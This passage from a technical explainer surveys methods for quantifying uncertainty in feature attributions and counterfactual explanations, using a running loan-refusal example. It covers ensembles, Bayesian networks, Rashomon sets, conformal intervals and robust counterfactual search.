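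Whether this spread casts doubt on the lender's explanation depends on the target quantity. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes an R package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes explanations of a model, a learner and a population. If the applicant asks why this model refused her, the target is the model, the answer is -0.10, and the other four models are irrelevant. If the lender asks how models trained by its usual procedure tend to treat her income, the target is the learner, and the spread is part of the answer. If the lender asks how income relates to repayment among real borrowers, the target is the population, which any trained model only approximates. Most of the methods below are for learners and populations.

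### Retraining the model

The most direct way to measure the spread is a bootstrap, which retrains the model many times on training sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original borrowers. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues varied the subset of training data and the random starting point, then took the mean and variance of each attribution across the resulting ensemble. This spread indicates what attributions another model trained in the same way might give. It covers only the choices the lender varied, so the spread across five models built from decision trees does not show what a neural network would have done.

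Shaikhina and colleagues also proved that the Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of its members' Shapley values:

$$\phi_i\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m\right)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m)$$

This holds because the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and weights average model outputs. If the lender scored applicants with the average of its five models, the exact income attribution for that combined model would be -0.07, however much the five models disagreed.

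In their experiments, the explanations varied most for people whose predictions were already uncertain. On census data, the average variance of exact Shapley values was about 0.00007 for ordinary cases and 0.00039 for uncertain ones, more than five times as high. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because attributions must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. Models that give different values for that difference must also give different values for at least one attribution.

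Models that give the same score can have different explanations. Two models could both score the applicant at 0.42, one with -0.10 for income and -0.09 for length of employment, the other with -0.02 for income and -0.17 for length of employment. A lender that checked only whether its models agreed on the score would miss this difference.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but the number of models needed may be manageable. In Shaikhina and colleagues' experiments, the variance estimates improved very little beyond about 60 models. Training more models gives a better estimate of the spread but doesn't reduce it. With 500 models instead of five, the lender might know the mean attribution very precisely and still find a standard deviation of 0.064.

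### Distributions of explanations

A Bayesian neural network gives a spread of explanations without a separate training run for every model. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights, given the data and a prior, rather than a single set of weights. Each draw from the distribution is a slightly different network with its own explanation. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) collects these explanations for images and takes percentiles at each pixel. Its "intersection" map uses the 5th percentile and highlights pixels that count as evidence for the prediction in about 95% of the sampled networks. Its "union" map uses the 95th percentile and includes pixels that count as evidence in only a few of them.

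If positive numbers represent contributions against the applicant, the five models in the loan example give income values of 0.10, 0.02, 0.15, -0.01 and 0.09. The lowest value is below zero, so income would not appear in an explanation that required all five models to agree. The values also form two groups, with three near 0.11 and two near zero, and the mean of 0.07 describes neither group. Bykov and colleagues similarly found seven groups when they clustered the explanations of a single picture of trousers. They suggest showing the average explanation for each group and the share of networks in it.

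One test of the percentile maps used handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where only the digit should matter. With an ensemble of 100 networks, 99.99% of the positive relevance in the intersection map fell on the digit, compared with 93.6% for the average map. The union map covered the digits better but put more relevance on the background. The intersection map was less reliable with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of weights with a bell curve around one trained network. In that case, 78% of its relevance fell on the digit, compared with 85% for the average map.

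On images of lung tissue, the union approach was better at finding the cancer cells that pathologists had marked. The score for matching the marked areas, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th.

These tests measure whether relevance falls where people think it should, but a network may really be using the background. In an example from Bykov and colleagues, a network recognised horses partly by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. The watermark appeared in the 5th percentile map, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it. Agreement between models can therefore confirm that they rely on a feature systematically, but it can't show that the feature is a valid basis for the decision.

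Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave this idea a general definition. Let $q$ be any probability distribution over models $\theta$, and let $\tau_x(\theta)$ be the explanation of case $x$ under model $\theta$. The explanation distribution $Q_x$ gives each set of explanations $A$ the probability of drawing a model whose explanation is in $A$:

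$$Q_x(A)=q\bigl(\{\theta:\tau_x(\theta)\in A\}\bigr)$$

If the lender's five models are equally likely, the probability that income's attribution is below -0.05 is 3/5. The definition works for any attribution method and any way of sampling models.

It also allows for methods such as LIME that add randomness of their own. Writing $\xi$ for that randomness and $R$ for one attribution, the total variance splits in two:

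$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb E_\xi[R\mid\theta]\bigr)+\mathbb E_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R\mid\theta)\bigr]$$

The first term is disagreement between models and the second is sampling error within a model. Suppose the five income attributions had been sampled estimates, each with a standard error of 0.02. Sampling error would then account for about 0.0004 of their total variance of 0.00415, or about a tenth, and extra computing could remove only that tenth. To separate the two terms, the lender would have to run the explanation several times on each model. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per model, so they could estimate only the total variance.

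Their theory includes a simple interval. If $S$ models and one further model are exchangeable, the further model's attribution falls between the $k$-th and $\ell$-th smallest of the $S$ values with probability

$$\frac{\ell-k}{S+1}$$

apart from ties. The range of the lender's five values, from -0.15 to +0.01, would therefore contain a sixth model's attribution with probability 4/6, or 67%. A range with 95% coverage needs 39 models. The guarantee is only about another draw from the same source of models. If the lender's approximation to the Bayesian distribution is poor, the interval will reliably contain the next draw from a poor approximation.

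Chen and colleagues bound this approximation error separately. The average of $S$ sampled attributions differs from the ideal average by at most

$$W_1(P_x,Q_x)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is the width of the range the attribution can take and $W_1$ is a distance between the ideal distribution $P_x$ and the approximate one. Drawing more models shrinks only the second term. For five models, a range of width 1 and 95% probability, that term is 0.61, which is far too loose to help with an attribution of -0.07. The first term is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the ideal distribution.

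In experiments on faults in electrical signals, averaging the explanations of five networks had mixed results. For the seven fault types where the test could distinguish between methods, the overlap between the highlighted region and the real fault rose from 0.26 to 0.30, but the share of relevance inside the fault fell from 17% to 15%.

### Intervals for the best model's explanation

A lender studying its borrowers in general, rather than explaining one refusal, would like an interval for the explanation of the best possible model. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) defines that model, $f^*$, as the one in a given class with the lowest expected error on the whole population. If the class contains the true relationship, $f^*$ is that relationship. The paper gives three ways to build an interval for the explanation $\phi(f^*)$, which can be an attribution for one applicant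 or a measure of global importance.

Their frequentist method needs no prior, but the class of models has to be simple enough that performance on the training data is a good guide to performance in general. Let $L(f)$ be a model's true average error, $L_n(f)$ its average error on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model that fits the training data best. Suppose that, with 95% probability, the two errors differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every model in the class. Then

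$$L_n(f^*)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\le L(\hat f)+\epsilon\le L_n(\hat f)+2\epsilon$$

The middle step holds because no model has a lower true error than $f^*$. If the lender's best model has a training error of 0.200 and $\epsilon$ is 0.010, the lender keeps every model with a training error up to 0.220 and reports the lowest and highest income attribution among them. These extremes are hard to find. Marx and colleagues search for them by training models on an objective that combines low error with an extreme attribution. The search may miss the true extremes, and the interval is then too narrow for the guarantee to apply.

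The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior distribution and takes quantiles of their attributions. With 39 draws, the 95% interval runs from the smallest attribution to the largest. The counting argument is the same as for Chen and colleagues' interval, but Marx and colleagues also assume that the true model is another draw from the posterior. The interval is then as likely to contain the true model's attribution as the next draw's. This assumption requires a correct prior and exact sampling, which is rarely feasible for neural networks.

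Their conformal method avoids sampling from the posterior. Nobody knows the true model's attribution for any real dataset, so Marx and colleagues calibrate on artificial datasets for which they do know it:

1. Draw a model from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Keep the real applicants, but use this model to generate new repayment outcomes for them.
3. Train a new model on the artificial outcomes in the usual way.
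4. Record the distance between the new model's attribution and the attribution under the artificial truth.

After 99 rounds, the 95th smallest distance is the threshold for 95% coverage. If that distance were 0.08, the interval around the lender's -0.10 would run from -0.18 to -0.02. The coverage is an average over true models drawn from the prior, so it may not hold for the lender's actual dataset.

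Marx and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They generated 100 true models and 100 observations from each, and aimed for 95% coverage of Shapley-based explanations. The naive method in the table refits the model many times and uses the spread of the results.

| Method | What it needs | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
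| Naive refitting | Nothing further | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | A sufficiently simple class of models | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | A prior and exact posterior samples | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | A prior | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive result shows a risk of relying on bootstraps and ensembles. When two features are almost interchangeable, a fitting procedure may divide the credit between them in much the same way every time, even if only one of them matters. The refitted models then agree on the same wrong answer. The frequentist intervals always contained the true value, but they were about four times as wide as the Bayesian and conformal ones.

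Coverage also depends on the prior. When Marx and colleagues generated the true models around a different mean from the one the prior assumed, coverage of the Bayesian intervals fell to 75.1%. The conformal intervals still had 98.7% coverage in that test, but their guarantee doesn't hold when the prior is wrong, and a different mistake could have lowered their coverage.

For neural networks, Marx and colleagues drew random weights from a bell curve centred on zero. A lender that did this would calibrate its intervals on artificial borrowers whose behaviour came from random networks, with little reason to think that real borrowers are similar. On real data, the conformal intervals were sometimes narrow enough to use. Displacement, horsepower and weight clearly had high importance in a dataset on car fuel consumption, but the intervals for a protein dataset were too wide for any useful ranking.

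### Ranges over all near-optimal models

The lender's five models are only a sample of the models that would have been accurate enough to use. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, look for the extremes among *all* such models. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. It contains every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

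$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E L(f)\le \mathbb E L(f_{\mathrm{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

Model reliance measures a feature's global importance as the model's error after someone scrambles the feature, divided by its error before. If the lender's model has an error of 0.20, and giving every applicant another person's income raises it to 0.25, its reliance on income is 1.25. A value of 1 means the model gains nothing from the feature. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance among the models in the Rashomon set.

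If the range for income ran from 1.00 to 1.40, the lender could have used an equally good model that ignored income. If it ran from 1.15 to 1.40, every good model in the class would need income to some extent. The range doesn't show how likely each value is, so 1.40 may come from a single model that nobody would train. The range also depends on $\epsilon$, which the lender has to choose. Marx and colleagues' frequentist interval uses the same kind of set, but the confidence level determines how much extra error the set allows.

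Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the real model, so they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did. The calculation is practical for linear models and some of their extensions, but Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for neural networks.

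A separate range for each feature doesn't show how a model's reliance on one feature varies with its reliance on another. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) represents each model in the set as a point that records how much the model relies on every feature. The resulting cloud of points could show the lender that models that rely little on income rely heavily on length of employment, in which case no good model ignores both.

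The Rashomon set changes with the data. Donnelly and colleagues (2023) found in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* that importance measures computed over the Rashomon set of one dataset are unstable when the data change slightly. To account for this, they resample the data many times, find all the good models for each resample, and combine the importance values into one distribution (described in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024). The lender could then distinguish a feature that matters in nearly every good model on nearly every resample from one that matters only for a particular sample of borrowers.

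### Confidence intervals for global importance

Statisticians have made more progress with average importance across a population, where ordinary confidence intervals are possible. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) applies the Shapley formula to predictive performance. The value of a set of features is the best performance any model could achieve with those features alone, measured, for example, by the share of variation in the outcome that it predicts. If debt and account age could predict 20% of the variation in repayment, and adding income raised this to 30%, income would contribute 10 percentage points to that set.

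Calculating feature importance exactly would require a separate model for every subset of features. Williamson and Feng proved that a random sample of subsets is enough, provided the number sampled grows in proportion to the number of observations $n$. The estimate then converges as fast as possible, and its error is approximately normal in large samples, which gives valid confidence intervals and tests. When they predicted deaths in hospital, different learning algorithms produced similar importance estimates, as expected when importance is defined for the population rather than for one model.

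People more often summarise SHAP by averaging the absolute or squared attributions over many cases. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs intervals for these averages when the attributions come from the true relationship between features and outcome. Simply estimating each attribution and averaging the squares carries over too much of the error in the estimates.

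Suppose income's true attribution is -0.10 for everyone and the estimate is -0.09. The squared value is then 0.0081 instead of 0.0100. Whitehouse and colleagues add a correction, which for squares is twice the estimated attribution multiplied by the remaining error. They estimate that error by comparing each applicant with randomly chosen other people. The correction would average 2 × (-0.09) × (-0.01) = 0.0018, raising the result to 0.0099. An error of 0.01 in the attribution then causes an error of only 0.0001 in the average. A further correction addresses errors in the model used to calculate the attributions.

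The corrections relax the requirement on the error in the estimated attributions from shrinking faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is generally impossible, to shrinking faster than $1/n^{1/4}$. The other estimated quantities must meet similar conditions. Flexible learning methods can meet all these requirements in favourable cases.

Absolute values need one more step because $|\phi|$ has a corner at zero, where the correction has no well-defined slope. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and increase $\beta$ as the sample grows. If $\beta$ grows too slowly, the smoothing distorts the answer, and if it grows too fast, the corner returns before the estimates are accurate enough.

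Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, estimates how much each feature contributes to the variation in a model's output. The method uses the original SHAP definition, which averages over people who share the known features. The value of a set $S$ is

$$V(S)=-\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(f(X)-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

so a set is valuable if knowing its features gives a good idea of the model's score. With nothing known about the applicant, the best guess is the average of 0.60, and the squared gap to her score of 0.42 is 0.0324. People with her income average 0.47, which reduces the squared gap to 0.0025. Income's contribution in this comparison is the difference, 0.0299. The importance of income is the Shapley-weighted average of such differences over all the sets it could join, averaged again over all applicants.

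Averages such as the 0.47 are difficult to estimate because few applicants have exactly the same income. Gnasso fits a statistical model of how the features vary together and draws artificial applicants from it. Using the same people to fit this model and to calculate the importance could make the results look too precise. Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the data, here into three parts. The method fits the model on two parts, calculates contributions for the people in the third, and repeats this until each part has been left out once.

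A second correction removes the bias that squaring introduces. Suppose the lender estimates the 0.47 by averaging 20 artificial applicants whose scores have a variance of 0.04. The estimate then has a variance of 0.04/20 = 0.002, which raises the expected squared gap from 0.0025 to 0.0045. Gnasso splits the 20 draws into two batches of ten and multiplies the two gaps together. If the batches averaged 0.50 and 0.44, the product would be (-0.08) × (-0.02) = 0.0016. Any single product may be too high or too low, but because the batches are independent, the expected value is exactly 0.0025.

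The interval is then the average contribution plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In simulations with five independent features, 500 observations and 100 replications, the 95% intervals had coverage between 0.91 and 0.96. With so few replications, a method with exactly 95% coverage would often give figures in this range.

Correlated features are a serious problem. At a correlation of 0.9 between two features, coverage fell to 0.73 for one and 0.68 for the other, and it fell further with more data. In another simulation, coverage for one of the correlated features was 0.76 with 500 observations, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.46 with 2,000. The reported standard error halved, from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual variation between replications only fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso describes the estimator as consistent because its bias disappears, but a consistent estimator's spread should also shrink toward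 zero, and these simulations don't show that.

The practical advice is to report one importance for a group of highly correlated features, or to estimate the standard error with a bootstrap. The lender, for example, might treat income and length of employment as a single reason if they are closely related among its borrowers.

Gnasso's claim that the method is the first to combine this conditional definition with valid large-sample intervals seems too strong. When $f$ is the true relationship, the target equals Williamson and Feng's explained-variation measure multiplied by the variance of the outcome, because the best forecast from a set of features is also a conditional average. The new method does add intervals for a fixed model that the lender chooses, even if it is not the best one.

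### Why one applicant is harder than an average

These large-sample guarantees do not carry over directly to the value of -0.10 for one applicant. A global average uses information from every borrower, so individual errors partly cancel and the standard error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Only borrowers similar to an applicant are directly informative about her attribution under the true relationship. Suppose the lender has 10,000 borrowers spread evenly over four features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and counts someone as similar if every feature lies within a window of width 0.2 around the applicant's. Then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the borrowers qualify, which is 16 people. An average over 16 people has a standard error 25 times as large as an average over 10,000. A wider window would include more people, but also more who differ from her, which biases the estimate. For that bias to disappear,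 the window would have to narrow as the data grew. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method of this kind for single SHAP values. It converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ and requires the assumption that attributions change smoothly from one applicant to the next.

Gnasso's conditional target has the same difficulty even for a fixed model, because the lender still has to learn how the other features vary among people with this applicant's income. This difficulty doesn't arise for a fixed model when software fills in missing features from other people, as in Merrick and Taly's method. The lender can then query its model about this applicant as often as it likes.

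### Intervals that the xplainfi package leaves out

The xplainfi package calculates SAGE values, which apply the Shapley formula to a model's overall error. It estimates them from random orderings of the features and uses the variance across orderings to decide when to stop. Earlier work had turned the same variances into intervals, but Burk and colleagues chose not to offer these as statistical inference "because their coverage is unclear". They would like to include more interval methods, but say that too few established techniques and coverage studies exist, and that offering unvalidated methods would be inappropriate.

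They do provide intervals for permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when someone shuffles a feature. These come from training and testing on repeated random splits of the data. The splits share many of the same people, so treating them as independent makes the intervals much too narrow. With $J$ splits, a standard correction by Nadeau and Bengio replaces the factor $1/J$ in the variance with

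$$\frac1J+\frac{n_{\mathrm{test}}}{n_{\mathrm{train}}}$$

The correction makes the interval about 2.9 times as wide for 15 splits that each use two thirds of the data for training. Burk and colleagues say that coverage improves but is still imperfect, and they call the correction experimental for other importance measures.

Gnasso cites the decision by Burk and colleagues to leave out intervals for conditional importance, and presents the new work as the missing coverage study. That work tests a different estimator from the one in xplainfi, mostly on five features with bell-shaped distributions, so the coverage of the omitted intervals is still unknown.

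## Mathematical guarantees for counterfactual explanations

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have accepted her if her income had been £6,000 higher, which would have raised her score from 0.42 to 0.51. The lender can confirm this by running its model on the changed application, so a counterfactual is easier to check than an attribution. A counterfactual also resembles an explanation that the EU's Court of Justice has suggested may be sufficient, which tells people how different personal data would have changed the result.

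Running the model still leaves four doubts:

1. A smaller change might have been enough.
2. The changed application might be unrealistic, such as a high income in the first week of a first job.
3. The lender may retrain its model before she reapplies, and the new model may refuse her.
4. Acting on the advice may not change the real outcome. If she earns more by taking an exhausting second job, she may be no likelier to repay.

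An exact search finds the closest application that the model would accept and proves that no closer one exists. Mixed-integer linear programming does this by describing the model as linear equations and yes-or-no choices. It works for decision trees and for neural networks made of linear pieces. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. On Californian housing data, the exact search changed the input by 0.02 on average and the gradient search by 0.08. On German Credit, the gradient search's answer changed the decision in only 84% of cases. Exact searches can be slow, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that the best solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

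The proof involves no probability, and it holds for one model, one applicant and one way of measuring distance. But the closest accepted application is only just acceptable, so it is especially vulnerable to the other sources of uncertainty.

### CONFEX

CONFEX keeps the exact search but allows only applications for which the outcome is fairly certain. It measures certainty with conformal prediction, which here produces a set of possible outcomes instead of an interval. For the lender, the set can contain repayment, default or both. Each outcome $y$ gets an error score

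$$s(x,y)=\max_{y'\neq y} l_{y'}(x)-l_y(x)$$

where $l_y$ is the model's raw score for that outcome before conversion to a probability. The set contains every outcome whose error score is at most a threshold $q$, which comes from held-out borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows. CONFEX then looks for the closest application $x'$ to the original $x_0$ whose set contains only the desired outcome $y^+$:

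$$\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{dist}(x_0,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{1-\alpha}(x')=\{y^+\}$$

With two outcomes, this amounts to requiring a safety margin. At a score of 0.51, the raw score for repayment exceeds the one for default by ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If $q$ is 0.6, the set contains both outcomes, and the applicant needs a margin above 0.6, or a score above about 0.65. If every extra £1,000 of income adds 0.06 to the margin, her income must rise by about £15,400 instead of £6,000.

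Using a single threshold for all applicants doesn't give a valid guarantee for counterfactuals, because conformal prediction assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones. A counterfactual is an invented application, selected because the model gives it a favorable decision. In CONFEX-Naive, the single-threshold version that Bilkhoo and colleagues tried, the search could end up in areas with no real data.

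Localised conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each candidate, using only the held-out borrowers within a distance $h$ (the bandwidth) of it. If the target is 90% and a candidate has eight or fewer such neighbours, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains both outcomes. The search then has to try another candidate, which keeps counterfactuals close to real people.

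Calculating these thresholds during the search is very slow, because the solver has to keep track of every held-out borrower. The practical version, CONFEX-Tree, prepares them in advance:

1. Separate the held-out borrowers by their categorical features, such as type of housing.
2. Split each group at the midpoint of its most spread-out feature, and repeat until no feature in a group has a range as large as $h$.
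3. Store the threshold and the midpoint of each resulting region.
4. During the search, treat a candidate as uncertain if any feature is more than $h/2$ from its region's midpoint.

The guarantee for each region $\mathcal X_g$ is

$$P\bigl(y\in C(x)\mid x\in\mathcal X_g\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The probability that the set contains a new borrower's real outcome is over the draw of the held-out borrowers and of that new borrower from the region. It therefore describes prediction uncertainty near the counterfactual. The model is fixed, so the probability does not account for retraining.

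The guarantee also applies to the region as a whole, not to the counterfactuals in it. Suppose a region has 100 borrowers. For 80, the prediction set contains both outcomes, so it can't be wrong. For the other 20, it contains only repayment, but ten default. Coverage is the promised 90%, yet half of the single-outcome predictions are wrong, and CONFEX chooses counterfactuals only from places with such predictions.

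Bilkhoo and colleagues tested for this problem. A counterfactual is an invented case with no real outcome, so they replaced each one with the closest real test case whose set contained only the desired outcome, and checked how often that outcome was right. The table shows their results for a neural network on the Californian data, with a target of 90%. Bandwidth is a multiple of the median distance between cases, and plausibility runs from -1 for outliers to 1 for cases that resemble the real data.

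| Method | Average distance | Plausibility | Coverage in the simulated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest accepted case | 0.02 | 0.38 | – |
| CONFEX-Naive | 0.03 | 0.36 | 71.1% |
| CONFEX-Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 100% |
| CONFEX-Tree, bandwidth 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 93.9% |
| CONFEX-Tree, bandwidth 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 69.3% |
| CONFEX-Tree, bandwidth 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 72.8% |

Only the two narrowest bandwidths reached the target. Their counterfactuals required changes six to ten times as large as the smallest one that would have worked, but were much more stable. After a slight change to the original case, the closest counterfactual moved on average by about four times its distance from that case, while CONFEX-Tree's counterfactual with the narrowest bandwidth moved by only 0.03 times its distance.

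The results on German Credit were worse. With a target of 99%, the neural network's search found no counterfactual for anyone at a bandwidth of 0.6. At 0.7 it found some, but only about 35% of the selected cases had the desired outcome in the simulated test. The dataset is probably too small for this target, because a region needs at least 99 held-out cases for a finite 99% threshold and the whole held-out set had about 200.

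A lender would therefore have to run this kind of test on its own data before relying on the stated 90%. It would also need spare data for calibration and a fairly small model. The networks in these experiments had 50 hidden units and the forests had five trees.

### Probability intervals for alternative cases

The Calibrated Explanations method changes one feature at a time and reports a calibrated probability and an interval for each alternative, such as "with an income above £34,000, the probability of repayment would be 0.54, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.60". It leaves the judgement to the reader. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works for a yes-or-no outcome.

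The interval comes from a technique called Venn-Abers calibration. The lender adds the altered case to its held-out borrowers as if the person had defaulted, and fits a curve from model score to repayment rate that never falls as the score rises. The height of the curve at the case's score is the lower bound, $p_{low}$. The lender then repeats this as if the person had repaid, which gives the upper bound, $p_{high}$. The single estimate is

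$$p=\frac{p_{high}}{1-p_{low}+p_{high}}$$

With bounds of 0.48 and 0.60, this is 0.60/1.12, or 0.54. Since the interval includes 0.50, the lender can't be confident that the alternative income makes repayment more likely than default.

The interval's guarantee holds only for groups, though Löfström and colleagues write that the interval must contain the true probability because the person will either repay or default and one of the two curves used the correct outcome. The bound from that curve is calibrated on average, over random draws of the held-out borrowers and an exchangeable new one. If half the people with a given score always repay and the other half never do, the interval will be close to 0.5, even though each person's own probability is 0 or 1. An altered application also isn't a random draw from the lender's applicants, so the same problem arises as for CONFEX-Naive.

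Löfström and colleagues introduce a version of the method that is about 100 times as fast on average, taking 0.002 seconds per explanation instead of 0.220. But it produces only feature weights with intervals, not alternative cases, so a lender that wants to give advice has to use the slower original.

A wide interval can be a warning, but it can also be desirable. In *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025) look for counterfactuals with wide intervals to teach people how a model behaves. In their example, someone has received several loans of £1,000 but is refused one of £2,000. This person would learn nothing new from a counterfactual of £1,000, but would learn more from one close to £2,000 with a different loan purpose.

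Their method represents what the person knows as a set of past applications and the bank's scores for them. From these it builds a conformal interval for the bank's score at any other point. A set of outcomes would be too coarse for this, since it can only contain one outcome or both. The method then minimises

$$\frac{1}{\text{interval width}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x')$$

among the cases that change the bank's decision. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 10 to this total and one from 0.2 to 0.9 adds only 1.4, so the search prefers the case that the person would find hardest to predict.

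The usual coverage guarantee for such an interval is a probability over random draws of the calibration cases and a new case exchangeable with them. It applies to the bank's score, not to whether the borrower repays. Bilkhoo and colleagues point out that the method doesn't preserve a formal guarantee for the counterfactuals it selects. Adams and colleagues use the interval's width to rank candidates, which doesn't require a formal guarantee.

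### Whether a retrained model would agree

Suppose the lender retrains its model ten times with new random starting points, and seven of the resulting models accept the applicant with a £6,000 rise. This gives a rough estimate of 70% for the share of all such models that would accept her, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%.

The lender can make its explanation more reliable by asking for a larger rise in income. In this example, the three remaining models would accept her after rises of £6,800, £7,900 and £9,600. If a higher income never hurts an application and the next model is exchangeable with these ten, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction shows that the next model has at least a $k/11$ chance of accepting her after a rise that is enough for $k$ of the ten.

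| Rise in income | Retrained models that accept | Chance that the next one accepts |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | 7 of 10 | at least 64% |
| £6,800 | 8 of 10 | at least 73% |
| £7,900 | 9 of 10 | at least 82% |
| £9,600 | 10 of 10 | at least 91% |

Raising the guarantee from 64% to 91% makes the required increase 60% larger. A 95% guarantee would take at least 19 retrained models. The probability is over the random starting points of both the ten models and the next one. If the lender later trains on borrowers from a recession, the guarantee no longer applies.

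Random forests offer a shortcut, because they already contain many separately trained models. A forest consists of decision trees that each vote to accept or refuse, and its score is the share of votes to accept. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, define a counterfactual method as robust with tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$P_\xi\bigl(T(x';\xi)=1\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where $T(x';\xi)=1$ means that a forest trained with random choices $\xi$ accepts the counterfactual $x'$. The probability is only over these choices, which determine the data sample for each tree and the features it may use. The training data stay fixed.

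If a newly grown tree has a probability $p$ of accepting $x'$, the number of votes in a forest of $N$ trees has a binomial distribution with parameters $N$ and $p$. The lender can work out how large $p$ has to be for a given reliability and require the present forest's score to reach that level. With 100 trees, this means about 55 votes for 80% reliability, 59 for 95% and 62 for 99%. A score of 0.51 isn't enough, because even if exactly 51% of all possible trees would accept the applicant, only about 62% of retrained forests would.

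A counterfactual right at the decision boundary of any large forest has about a 50% chance of staying valid after the forest is retrained. In experiments the chance was often lower. Forel and colleagues trained forests of 100 trees, found the closest counterfactuals for 200 cases per dataset, and retrained on the same data. The share that stayed valid was 92% for COMPAS, 35% for German Credit and 17% for a dataset of spam emails. The search looks for the closest point that gets half the votes, so it favours points where the current trees happen to give the desired outcome more votes than retrained trees typically would. Requiring the counterfactual to resemble real data didn't solve the problem.

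Raising the required score worked on every dataset except the spam emails, which have 57 continuous features. There the researchers had to add a margin for the error in estimating $p$ from the trees in one forest. With a standard 95% margin, the requirement for 100 trees would rise from 59 votes to 69. They found that most of the gain in reliability required little extra distance, and suggest 80% as a reasonable compromise. Results were similar when they added new data before retraining, although their definition doesn't cover that case.

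The proofs cover less than the experiments. Forel and colleagues proved that the method finds the closest robust counterfactual as the number of models in the ensemble grows without limit, but only if those models are convex. Trees with a single split qualify and ordinary trees don't. For a finite ensemble, they require every model to accept the counterfactual. With $k$ continuous features out of $d$, the chance that it isn't robust is then at most

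$$\delta=\exp\!\Bigl[\bigl(2^{d-k}(k+1)-1\bigr)\bigl(\ln(1/\alpha)+\alpha\bigr)-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}N\Bigr]$$

The loan model has four features, all continuous. To be 95% sure of 90% reliability, a lender would need 253 single-split trees, all voting to accept. For 95% reliability, it would need 608. The second probability, $\delta$, is taken over the random training of the current ensemble.

Researchers use the word "robust" for several different properties. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes robustness to changes in the input, imperfect execution of the advice, disagreement between models, and later changes to the model. A guarantee about model changes may cover only one type of change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested APΔS, a method that certifies counterfactuals against random changes to a model's parameters.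 Under small parameter changes, 94% to 100% of its counterfactuals stayed valid. Across all the types of change in the benchmark, which included retraining, the figure for a breast cancer dataset fell to 58.5%.

Another method, RNCE, certifies only against small parameter changes, but its counterfactuals remained valid for 97.9% to 99.2% of retrained or redesigned models. *Robust to Which Model Change?* attributes this to the benchmark's particular retraining procedures, and warns that a different procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

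### Advice that satisfies several models at once

A lender may have a fixed list of equally accurate models, perhaps of different types, and want advice that satisfies all of them. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, sets a budget $\delta$ for the size of the change and looks for the application that does best with the least favourable model:

$$\min_{x:\,c(x_0,x)\le\delta}\ \max_{i}\ \ell(h_i(x),1)$$

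Here $c$ is the cost of the change, $h_i(x)$ is the score from model $i$, and the loss $\ell$ falls as that score rises. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all the models and finds the change with the lowest weighted loss. It then increases the weights of the models that gave the changed input the lowest scores, and repeats.

After $T$ rounds with $n$ models, the distance from the best possible solution is at most

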